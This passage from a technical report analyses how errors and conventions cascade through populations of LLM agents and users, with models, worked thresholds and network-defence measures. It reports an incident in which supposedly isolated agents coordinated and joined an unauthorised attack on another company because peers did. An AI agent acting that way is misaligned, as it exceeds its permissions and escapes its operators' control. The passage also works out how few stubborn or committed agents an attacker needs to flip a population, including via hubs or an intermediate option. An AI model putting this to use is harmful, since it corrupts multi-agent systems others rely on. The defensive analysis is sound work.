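De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents, which hold one opinion whatever the others do, and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to "biological sex classification", and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On energy, 225 stubborn agents also moved a group of 50, but the group went back to renewables as soon as they were removed, as the theory predicts for a pair outside the boundary.

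A slower version of the experiment went step by step from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, and back again. The group kept its opinion up to a certain number of stubborn agents, then switched abruptly. On the way back, it switched at a different number. Between the two thresholds, the same mix of agents can hold either opinion depending on what happened earlier, which physicists call hysteresis. The agents had no memory, so their current opinions were the only record of the past.

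Both thresholds follow from β and h. Let z be the number of stubborn agents for each regular one, and suppose that they all support the second opinion. The regular agents respond to M, the balance of opinion among everyone they see:

M = (m − z)/(1 + z), with m = tanh[β(M + h)]

The population flips when the settled state merges with the unstable one. As before, this happens where the slopes match, which now requires β(1 − m²) = 1 + z. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the three equations give m = 0.60, M = 0.25 and z = 0.28. A population of 1,000 regular agents therefore flips when about 284 stubborn agents join it. Just before the flip, 80% of the regular agents still hold their favoured opinion, compared with 99% when there are no stubborn agents.

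After the flip, the stubborn agents can leave and the population stays at m = −0.93. By the same calculation, flipping it back takes about 110 stubborn agents on the favoured side (z = 0.11). Flipping a population towards its bias takes fewer stubborn agents than flipping it against its bias. Across all models and pairs, De Marzo and colleagues observed thresholds that clustered around the predicted ones.

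As with the invoice formats, you couldn't predict the flip from the branching number R, which is only about β(1 − m²) = 0.11 before the stubborn agents arrive.

Stronger conformity also makes the population harder to both corrupt and repair. With β = 3 instead of 2, the first flip takes about 430 stubborn agents and the flip back takes about 230. De Marzo and colleagues report that adversarial agents making up less than 10% of the population were enough in some cases. According to the equation, flipping a group against its bias takes that few agents only if β is below about 1.5.

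With 200 queries at an even split, h is uncertain by about 0.04 even if β is known exactly, so the first threshold could be anywhere between 250 and 320 agents. The threshold also depends on how often agents see an opinion, rather than how many hold it. If each stubborn agent posts five times as often as a regular one, 57 can have the same effect as 284 posting at the regular rate. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need a population, since a single agent will respond in the same way to an invented list of peers.

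### Critical masses in naming games

In a second line of experiments, each agent sees only one other at a time. In the naming game, two agents meet and each proposes a name. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, agents chose from ten names and remembered their last five encounters. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The populations reliably agreed on one name without a leader. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes, payoffs that reward matching are known to produce conventions, so the agreement itself is less informative than how easily a minority can overturn it.

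Human groups are the usual benchmark. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues placed committed minorities in groups of people who had already agreed on a convention. Minorities of roughly 25% consistently overturned the convention, while smaller ones generally failed. The researchers expected this threshold to vary with the setting. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%, and according to Ashery and colleagues, some observers of real societies have proposed values as low as 0.3%.

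*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) summarises results from Ashery and colleagues, in which the critical mass for flipping a population of AI agents ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. In their own simulations of 10,000 agents, Passaro, Flint and colleagues show that the critical mass also depends on the direction of the flip. For each of eleven word pairs, they measured the critical mass for overturning the word the population prefers and for overturning the other word. The table gives the medians for populations in which any agent can meet any other.

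| Model | To overturn the preferred word | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

These figures are shares of the whole population, whereas z is the number of stubborn agents per regular agent. Converted to population shares, the two thresholds in the worked example are 22% and 10%. The asymmetry is similar, although the agents see far less of the population. In the most extreme case, Llama populations that started in full agreement on "short" rather than "tall" abandoned "short" without any committed agents. This resembles an opinion pair outside De Marzo's boundary, where there is only one stable state.

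The critical mass for human groups is a poor default for agents, because it is too high for some models and too low for others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a critical mass for seven. None fell in the human range, which the benchmark sets at 21% to 25%. Two models tipped at 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two others, no minority of any size tested overturned the convention.

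### How group size changes the outcome

A pilot with ten agents may settle on a different convention from a deployment with a thousand. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in a two-word game, given every possible memory of up to five encounters. They then had simulated agents draw their words from these probabilities, which made it practical to study populations of many thousands. In smaller populations, the results closely matched those of agents that queried the model at every step.

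GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but groups of three agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead by luck in the first few encounters soon fills everyone's memory. This luck averages out in a large group, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to mixed memories determines the result.

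Beyond a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A group can also settle on a word that its members don't prefer individually. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". For two other pairs, large Llama populations never agreed.

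Predictability of this kind is little evidence of security. Flint and colleagues calculated that, in an infinitely large population, both words are stable once everyone uses them, for some models and word pairs. In these cases, a large population that starts from scratch never settles on the second word, so repeating tests from scratch would not reveal that it is stable. A committed minority can still push the population to that word, and the population will then keep using it. Tests should therefore include groups that start in full agreement on the unwanted option.

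Group size also affects conformity when agents see everyone's opinion. In groups of 20 to 500, De Marzo and colleagues found that β held steady or rose with size, while the bias h tended to shrink. They suggest that a long list of peers outweighs the agent's own leaning. This would make larger groups somewhat easier to trap, so an operator should not apply β and h measured with a list of 20 peers to a list of 500.

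### Indirect routes through a third option

Most real choices have more than two options, and an attacker can move a population to one option by way of another. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) for the point that a larger set of conventions opens these indirect routes between stable states and so changes how hard an attack is.

The equation for stubborn agents shows that an attacker can use fewer of them by moving a population through an intermediate option. Suppose agents with β = 2 choose among three invoice formats. At an even split between two formats, they pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, so h is 0.1 for each pair. If their preferences are consistent, they pick A over C 69% of the time, and h is 0.2. Moving 1,000 agents directly from A to C takes about 397 stubborn agents. But 284 are enough to move them from A to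 B, and the same 284 can then switch to C and move them from B to C. The indirect route takes 28% fewer stubborn agents but more time.

This treats each step as a choice between two formats and ignores the few agents that would pick the third. Going through an intermediate format takes fewer agents because it splits one large bias into two small ones, so the advantage disappears if no option lies in between. The operator needs to know the smallest number of agents that could move the population to the unwanted state. With three options, this is the smaller of the number needed for the direct flip and the number needed for the harder step of the detour. An intermediate format may be left unguarded because it looks harmless.

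### What remains unproved about deployed agents

De Marzo's agents had to name one of two opinions, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. They could not look anything up, ask a user or leave the matter open. A deployed agent can often do all of these, and any of them might weaken conformity. If β fell to 1, the trap would vanish. But agents can conform even when a question has a right answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that models that had passed a simple visual test on their own confidently gave wrong answers under peer pressure. Conformity also occurs outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that, during an unauthorised attack on another company's systems, reasoned that they should continue because their peers were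 doing it. This incident is evidence of conformity, but it can't be used to estimate β.

De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of their prompt on three models. The curve kept its shape, but β and h shifted enough that some opinion pairs might be inside the boundary with one prompt and outside it with another. The measurement is therefore valid only if it uses the prompt that the deployed agents receive.

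Memory is a larger gap between the naming game and deployment. An agent in the game forgets the old convention after five encounters with committed agents, whereas a deployed agent may keep files and logs for weeks. The deployed agent would probably be slower to change, which would protect a healthy population but also delay the repair of one that had flipped. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered them, and the main effects of group size remained.

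Agents with longer histories do form conventions. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) shows this with two recent cases. In Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small populations for days or weeks, agents coined expressions that others picked up. The agents in the OpenAI incident developed rules for signing messages and sharing files. Baronchelli, who helped develop the naming game, cautions that neither case demonstrates the sharp transition found in the simple model, and that the experimenters ran each Emergence world only once.

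De Marzo, Flint and Passaro tested only populations in which every agent ran on the same model, but a market or supply chain may contain a dozen models. Their equations extend to mixtures if one averages the models' curves rather than their parameters. Suppose half the agents have β = 2 and h = 0.5, and the other half have β = 2 and h = −0.5. Averaging the parameters gives β = 2 and no bias, which predicts that the population settles on one side. Averaging the curves gives a slope of only 0.84 at an even split, and the population stays divided. Real mixtures may be less balanced, because De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean the same way on most topics.

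These calculations also assume that every agent can see or meet every other. Passaro and colleagues found that, for most of their models, populations on sparser networks were easier to tip, so a real network may tip at a smaller critical mass than the one measured in a well-mixed group.

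## Mapping the network and finding where its shape raises or lowers the threshold

The same agents can be safe on one network and dangerous on another. So besides measuring how an agent responds, an operator needs to map who influences whom and calculate how the shape of the network moves the threshold.

### Which records show influence, and which links they miss

One agent influences another when the other reads its text. The best record of the network is therefore a log of everything each agent reads and where it came from. Most operators have a less complete record, such as a list of which agents are allowed to message each other.

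Such a list can be badly wrong. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on another company's systems. The network was supposed to have no links, but it had a hub, since nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

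Message logs are better, but they miss links that run through shared documents and tools. If 80 agents read and edit the same document, each can influence the other 79 without sending a message. A shared tool has the same effect if its output depends on earlier callers' inputs. The map should include such documents and tools as nodes, since one of them may be the largest hub.

People also create links that don't appear in any agent's log, for example when a manager copies text from one agent to another. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how instructions that people write into their agents' configurations can spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents also trade tools. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that many of these agents also work as personal assistants or programmers. What they pick up on Moltbook may therefore travel to places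 that the platform's records don't cover. An operator can look for hidden links by planting a harmless invented phrase in one agent's output and searching the other agents' output for it a few days later.

### What Moltbook shows about real agent networks

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where agents post and comment while people watch. Its posts are public, which has made it the best-studied large network of agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) maps its first week, drawing a link whenever one agent commented on another's post or replied to its comment. The network had 22,021 agents and 209,504 links. The average agent had 19 links and the median agent five, while the most active had 16,879. Two agents were 2.4 steps apart on average. A core of 140 agents each had links to at least 49 others in the core.

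Most of this attention went one way, with only 13% of links reciprocated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 1% for the first 12 days, but the two studies counted links differently. Price and colleagues could collect only direct comments on posts, and at most 100 per post, so their map is missing links around the most popular agents.

A comment shows that the commenter has read the post, so influence runs from the author to the commenter. It also runs the other way if the author reads the comments. Direction matters because an agent must both pick up errors from many others and pass them on to many others to spread them widely. Price and colleagues found that these were largely separate roles. The 20 agents that ranked highest for commenting on others did not overlap with the 20 that ranked highest for attracting comments. An agent called Senator_Tommy received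 comments from 288 agents but commented on only 12, while another, eudaemon_0, received comments from 423 and commented on 401. The number of routes an error can take through an agent is the product of the two figures, about 3,500 for Senator_Tommy and 170,000 for eudaemon_0. Eudaemon_0 therefore has about 49 times as many routes, although its audience is only about one and a half times as large.

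A network built from comments understates influence because it doesn't record who read a post without commenting, while linking every pair of agents that posted in the same forum overstates it. Price and colleagues found about 32 million such pairs, because nearly every agent posted in one general forum, but only 108,512 pairs linked by a comment.

A map also goes out of date. Price and colleagues found that half of all accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable set of central agents in Moltbook's daily networks. Studies disagree even about basic features. Li and colleagues found strong clustering (an agent's contacts were often in contact with each other), but *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found relatively little.

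It is also uncertain how much of this activity came from people. Moltbook's agents normally check the site on a fixed schedule, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly, 55% irregularly, and 30% fell in between. When the site reopened after a 44-hour shutdown and owners had to log their agents in again, the irregular accounts returned first, which supports the method. But technical faults can also make an agent post irregularly, and irregular accounts were no more likely than others to post promotional content, so 55% is a rough estimate of the share of accounts that people prompted. The same paper cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered,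 an average of 88 each. An owner can therefore send the same instruction to many agents without the agents messaging each other.

### The epidemic threshold

Suppose that an error spreads like an infection. One exposure can be enough, every exposure carries the same risk, and an agent can fall for the error again after someone has corrected it. Let λ be the average number of times that an affected agent passes the error to one particular contact before it is corrected. The error can persist only if λ is above the epidemic threshold:

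λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degree, which grows quickly when a few agents have very many contacts. Degree is squared because the number of contacts affects both how likely an agent is to catch the error and how many others it then exposes. An agent with 80 contacts is 20 times as likely to catch the error as one with four and then exposes 20 times as many others, so it contributes 400 times as much to ⟨k²⟩.

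If agents never fall for the same error twice, an affected agent can't pass the error back to the contact it came from. With the same response at every degree, Watts' sum for R then gives a slightly higher threshold, ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), which also appears in *A General Framework for Complex Network Applications* (2015). This threshold applies to the probability of passing the error along one link. The table compares four networks, and its last column gives R for a one-time error when that probability is 0.05.

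| Network | Mean degree | Threshold, repeatable error | Threshold, one-time error | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has 4 contacts | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Every agent has 8 contacts | 8 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 5% have 80 contacts, the rest 4 | 7.8 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 2.1 |
| 5% have 20 contacts, the rest 4 | 4.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Giving one agent in 20 a large number of contacts cuts the threshold from 0.25 to 0.023. Sharing almost the same number of links evenly cuts it only to 0.13, so proportionally, most of the drop comes from the unequal distribution of links rather than from the extra links.

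### Capping contacts and protecting hubs

Limiting the best-connected agents to 20 contacts raises the threshold about sixfold, from 0.023 to 0.14. It also removes 38% of the links, which people may need. If the operator instead redistributes those links equally among the other 95% of agents, keeping the mean degree at 7.8, the threshold is still 0.11.

Where links run one way, how much a hub spreads depends on the number of sources it reads multiplied by the number of agents that read it, so limiting either number is enough. A bulletin that thousands of agents read poses little risk of spreading other agents' errors if it draws on only two sources. It can still do great damage if the error starts in one of those sources or in the bulletin itself.

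Checking hubs can work as well as cutting their links. Suppose a check stops nine out of ten errors at the 5% of agents with 80 contacts. R then falls from 2.1 to 0.28 without removing any links. The same check on a random 5% of agents lowers R only to 2.0.

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) shows how much Moltbook depends on a small share of its accounts. The study removed accounts from a network of about 40,000 and measured the largest group that stayed connected. Removing a random 20% left 78% of the network connected. Removing the 20% whose comments reached the most other accounts left only 15%, and removing the 20% that received comments from the most other accounts left 49%. Sodano and colleagues present this dependence as a weakness, which it is if the aim is to keep agents connected, but it also means that shutting off a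 small share of accounts can do a great deal to contain a cascade.

### Where the formula gives the wrong threshold

In an infinitely large network whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero, as *Epidemic spreading in complex networks with degree correlations* explains. A finite network always has a threshold above zero, even if it has hubs. For Moltbook, Sodano and colleagues estimate an exponent of 1.5 and *MoltGraph* (2026) reports values between 1.95 and 2.83, but a pure power law fits the data poorly in both cases. An operator should therefore calculate the threshold from the actual list of degrees rather than from a fitted exponent.

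Even the actual degrees can be misleading. Moltbook's most active agent has 16,879 links, which alone are enough to push λ_c below 0.0015. But most of those links almost certainly come from commenting on others, and one agent that mainly comments doesn't make the whole network that prone to cascades.

The formula can also overestimate the threshold, because it is exact only if contacts change constantly. On a network with fixed links, a large hub and its contacts can keep reinfecting each other, and *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) shows that the threshold for repeatable errors goes to zero as the largest hub grows. A hub with k contacts can sustain an error once λ exceeds roughly 1/√k. In a network of 100,000 agents where one has 1,000 contacts and the rest have four each, the formula gives a threshold of 0.15, but the hub can sustain the error from about 0.03.

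Strong clustering raises the threshold. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* found a threshold well above zero in highly clustered networks with hubs, and in one test the usual formula gave a value at least ten times too low. The hubs there had mostly poorly connected neighbours, so an error that spread from a hub soon had few new nodes to reach. Moltbook's hubs also tend to connect with agents that have few links.

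More basically, the formula applies only to things that one contact can pass on. A corrupted file or a wrong figure that agents copy without checking may spread this way. Opinions and conventions often don't, because an agent with many contacts takes little notice of any one of them. Suppose an agent with k contacts adopts an opinion after a single exposure with probability 0.2/k. This probability is still 0.05 for agents with four contacts, but it is 0.0025 for those with 80. In the network with uncapped hubs, this reduces R from 2.1 to 0.17.

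If an agent changes only after two of its contacts agree, R is zero for a lone fault, however large the hubs are. Clustering can then help a disturbance spread, because two agents in the same close group are more likely to reach the same third agent. The measured response functions show which case applies. The epidemic formula is a reasonable guide if the response to a single contact is about the same at every degree. If that response falls as degree rises, the right calculation is Watts' sum with the measured values.

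### How network shape changes which conventions survive

For conventions, Passaro and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, published in October 2026. They took the word-choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured for the same four models, and simulated the naming game in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared four networks:

- a well-mixed population, in which everyone can meet everyone;
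- a network with hubs, in which half the agents have four or five contacts and 2.5% have between 36 and 100;
- a more equal network, in which 84% have four or five contacts;
- a regular network, in which everyone has exactly four contacts.

Agents agreed fastest in the well-mixed population and slowest on the regular network, with the other two in between. This order held for GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, but with Llama, some word pairs showed no clear effect and three reversed the order completely.

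The network rarely changed which word won. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 settled on the same word on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In well-mixed populations of 10,000, GPT-4o always settled on "she" rather than "he", but on the regular network "he" won 95% of the time. The reversal became stronger in larger populations, so chance in small populations does not explain it.

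Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more, but always did on the regular network and the more equal one. To find out why, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. The agents then failed to agree at any population size. Agreement had depended on agents repeatedly meeting the same neighbours, which let them settle on a word locally before it spread. For word pairs on which agents agreed with or without reshuffling, keeping the same neighbours usually slowed agreement, because local groups held on to conflicting words. Reshuffling sped up agreement by 14% in the median case and by 45% in the ten slowest.

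Passaro and colleagues also placed committed agents in populations of 10,000 that had already settled on a word. The table gives the median critical mass across models, word pairs and both directions.

| Where the committed agents sit | Network with hubs | More equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

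No case contradicted this order, though some were tied. Results varied widely around the medians. For six of nine Llama word pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the less preferred word. Seven conventions fell only when every agent was committed, all in tests that placed committed agents in the least-connected positions first.

The medians in each column agree closely when they are converted from shares of agents to shares of link ends. On the network with hubs, the best-connected 3% of agents have about 16% of all link ends, as do a random 16% of agents and the 35% with the fewest links. On the more equal network, all three shares are about 13%. This makes sense because an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many encounters in the simulation. These shares are calculated from medians, so individual word pairs may differ.

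Hubs therefore matter less for conventions than for infections. An agent with 80 contacts counts 20 times as much as one with four for a convention, compared with 400 times as much for an infection. An attacker can still control the fewest agents by targeting hubs. In the worked example with 80-contact hubs, the hubs hold 51% of all link ends, so an attacker who needs 16% of link ends must control a little under a third of the hubs, or 1.6% of all agents. With a cap of 20 contacts, the attacker would need about 3.8% of all agents.

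The next table sets the well-mixed critical masses given earlier beside the medians for the other three networks, with committed agents in random positions.

| Model and word to overturn | Regular, 4 contacts | More equal | With hubs | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, preferred | 12% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, other | 5% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Phi-4, preferred | 13% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
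| Phi-4, other | 10% | 12% | 19% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B, preferred | 42% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B, other | 7% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, preferred | 31% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Sparser networks were easier to tip for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ's less preferred words. This is probably because some agents happen to have two committed agents among their four contacts, so they convert first and then sway their neighbours. QwQ's preferred words showed no clear trend, and Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn on sparse networks. Llama's other words were so easy to overturn on every network that the network made no significant difference. An operator therefore can't correct a well-mixed estimate with a standard factor, and has to simulate the specific model on the specific network.

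### What clustering, communities and sparse links cost

Fewer links per agent make it harder for an infection-like error to spread, but they slow down agreement. On a regular network where each agent had four contacts, QwQ agents took up to 12 times as long to agree as in a well-mixed population. With 16 contacts they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. The epidemic thresholds for these networks are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004. Going from 256 contacts to 16 therefore raises the threshold by a factor of 16 with a modest delay, while going from 16 to four raises it by another factor of four but slows agreement much more.

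Clustering raises the threshold for simple spreading because some links lead to agents that the error has already reached. If each agent's four contacts form two pairs, and the two agents in each pair are also in contact with each other, the threshold for a one-time error rises from 0.33 to 0.40. *Propagation dynamics on networks featuring complex topologies* (2010) proves more generally that a network of close-knit groups usually has a higher threshold than an otherwise equivalent random network.

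Dividing the network into separate communities can do more to contain a cascade, provided that few links run between them. For example, an organisation might have teams of 100 agents, where an error that enters a team reaches every member. If each team has ten outgoing links to other teams, and each link passes the error on with probability 0.05, an affected team infects at most 0.5 other teams on average. The cascade then stops after about two teams, even though every team is far above the threshold internally. With 30 outgoing links per team, the average can be as high as 1.5, and the error can spread across the whole organisation. Keeping each team below 20 outgoing links holds the average below one, so the cascade dies out.

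Moltbook's communities would make poor barriers. Price and colleagues divided the comment network into 56 communities, and 70% of the links ran between them.

A team with few outside contacts can also settle on a bad convention and keep it, because its members mostly interact with each other. If an operator wants to stop errors that spread fast but keep conventions easy to correct, links that carry files or executable instructions are good candidates for cutting, while links that only let teams compare results are worth keeping.

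### Two networks that depend on each other

These calculations treat the agents as a single network. But agents rely on tools, databases and payment services, and some of those services rely on agents to keep them running. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) showed that two networks that depend on each other can collapse together after a loss that either could survive alone.

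In this model, each node in network A is paired with one node in network B. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. Their loss cuts other nodes in B off from the main body, causing those nodes and their partners in A to fail. Failures continue back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

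Two coupled random networks with the same mean degree ⟨k⟩ keep a connected main body only if the share of nodes left after the initial failure is above 2.4554/⟨k⟩. For a single random network, the limit is 1/⟨k⟩. With a mean degree of 4, the main body of a single network shrinks gradually and disappears once 75% of the nodes have failed. The coupled pair collapses when the initial failure reaches about 39%, and the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to practically zero. After an initial loss of 35%, nearly half of the nodes would still be working, so an operator would see little sign that the pair was close to collapse.

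Hubs make coupled networks more fragile. A single network with a few hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures hit nodes with few connections. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, at the same mean degree, a smaller initial failure destroyed both networks when connections were spread less evenly across nodes.

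Shur-Ofry, in *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, argues that AI regulation should take account of failures that cascade between networks in this way. The model fits some systems of agents better than others. Power stations and the computers that control them come close to its assumptions, but many agents can keep working without a connection to the main body, or switch to another tool when one fails. If enough nodes have such a fallback, the loss becomes gradual. To find the dangerous cases, an operator can list which services each agent can't work without and which agents each service can't work without, then look for loops. For example, a payment service may need a monitoring agent that needs the payment service to buy its computing time. A small prepaid reserve would break that loop.

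## Adding the users: when people pass a disturbance on and when they stop it

Users and agents also form a pair of coupled networks. A disturbance can survive by passing back and forth between them, even if it would die out in either one alone. In the earlier example, the manager believed a wrong delivery date from one agent and had another rebook the lorries, so the error passed between two agents that never exchanged a message. Loops like this take hours or weeks and don't change the models. Retraining on users' ratings and posts is a separate, slower loop.

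### A threshold for agents and users together

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease spreads in groups that differ in how easily they catch it. According to *Mathematical epidemiology*, they then have to count how many cases one infected member of each group causes in every group. For agents and users, this takes four numbers:

- a, the average number of further agents that an affected agent affects directly;
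- b, the average number of users that an affected agent affects;
- c, the average number of agents that an affected user affects;
- d, the average number of further users that an affected user affects.

Suppose a and d are both below 1. Through links between agents alone, one faulty agent leads to 1/(1 − a) affected agents, counting itself. Together they affect b/(1 − a) users. Each of these users starts a chain of 1/(1 − d) users, and each user in the chain affects c agents. By way of users, one faulty agent therefore produces bc/[(1 − a)(1 − d)] new faulty agents, and each of these starts the process again. The threshold is where this number equals 1:

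(1 − a)(1 − d) = bc

With a = 0.6 and d = 0.3, each group is subcritical on its own. On average, an error among agents reaches 2.5 agents, and an error among users reaches about 1.4 users. But if b = 0.7 and c = 0.4, both sides of the equation equal 0.28, and the combined network is exactly critical.

The branching number of the whole network is

R = ½ [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

This is the factor by which the number of newly affected nodes changes each generation, once the mix of agents and users has settled. It is the dominant eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of a, b, c and d, and *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* defines the reproduction number of a disease in the same way. The next table shows the average size of a cascade that starts with one agent for different values of c, with a, b and d as in the example.

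| c | R | Affected agents | Affected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 0.97 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

An operator who tested the agents without users would expect 2.5 affected agents in every row. Users work like extra links between agents and raise a to a + bc/(1 − d). In the row with c = 0.3, this is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

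An operator can estimate the four numbers from past incidents by tracing where each affected agent and user got the error. Suppose 20 initial faults led to 200 affected agents, including the first 20, and 200 affected users. Of the other 180 agents, 120 got the error from an agent and 60 from a user. Of the users, 140 got it from an agent and 60 from another user. Dividing each count by the 200 agents or 200 users that could have passed the error on gives a = 0.6, b = 0.7, c = 0.3 and d = 0.3. The agents' logs may show only the 120 cases, so the operator has to ask people about the rest.

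The threshold equation works only if a and d are both below 1. With a = d = 1.5 and b = c = 0.3, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.09, which looks safe, but errors spread without limit among both agents and users. A misled user mostly instructs the agent that misled her, which already has the error, so c should count only the other agents she passes it to.

### How much users have to stop

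Users can also limit the spread of errors. Suppose each faulty agent would affect 1.2 others on average, so that errors can spread among agents without limit. If users must approve agents' actions and they stop a quarter of the faulty ones, a falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. Errors then reach ten agents on average before dying out. Stopping one faulty action in six would lower a to exactly 1.

This assumes that users never pass an error on themselves. If they do, with b = 0.7, c = 0.4 and d = 0.3 as before, they add 0.4 to a and must stop half of the faulty actions just to reach the threshold. If a user who catches an error also doesn't believe it, b falls in the same proportion as a, and stopping 37.5% is enough to reach the threshold. So whether people damp a cascade depends on how often they catch errors and what they do with the ones they miss.

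### How strongly agents influence users

The number b depends on how many users an agent reaches and how likely each is to accept what it tells them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how readily people accept a machine's answer. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

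A new group then judged faces. After each judgement, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. People switched in 33% of cases when the classifier disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. Most of this difference came from whether the answer was labelled as a machine's or a person's. People switched in 32% of cases when the researchers presented human answers as a machine's, and in 17% when they presented the machine's answers as a person's.

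The participants also learned the bias. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, rose from 50% before the interaction to 61% in its last block. A bias of 3 percentage points in the first group had grown to 11 points in people who had never met that group. The bias did not grow in a matching chain made up only of people. The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and leaning towards the more common answer improved its predictions. Its own bias stayed at 3% when Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, but its answer was "more sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with the same bias.

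The same link can also spread corrections. In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they believed it had influenced them less. An operator therefore can't measure b by asking users how much an agent has swayed them.

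Political opinions are harder to move than guesses about faces. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

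The AI systems' advantage came from speed and volume. They replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Delays and length limits might therefore reduce b by about 30%, at least where persuasion depends on argument.

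Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both persuaded about equally well. LSE's *chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports on earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, in which arguments packed with factual claims persuaded best but tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a user who passes on a new belief within days can still keep a cascade going.

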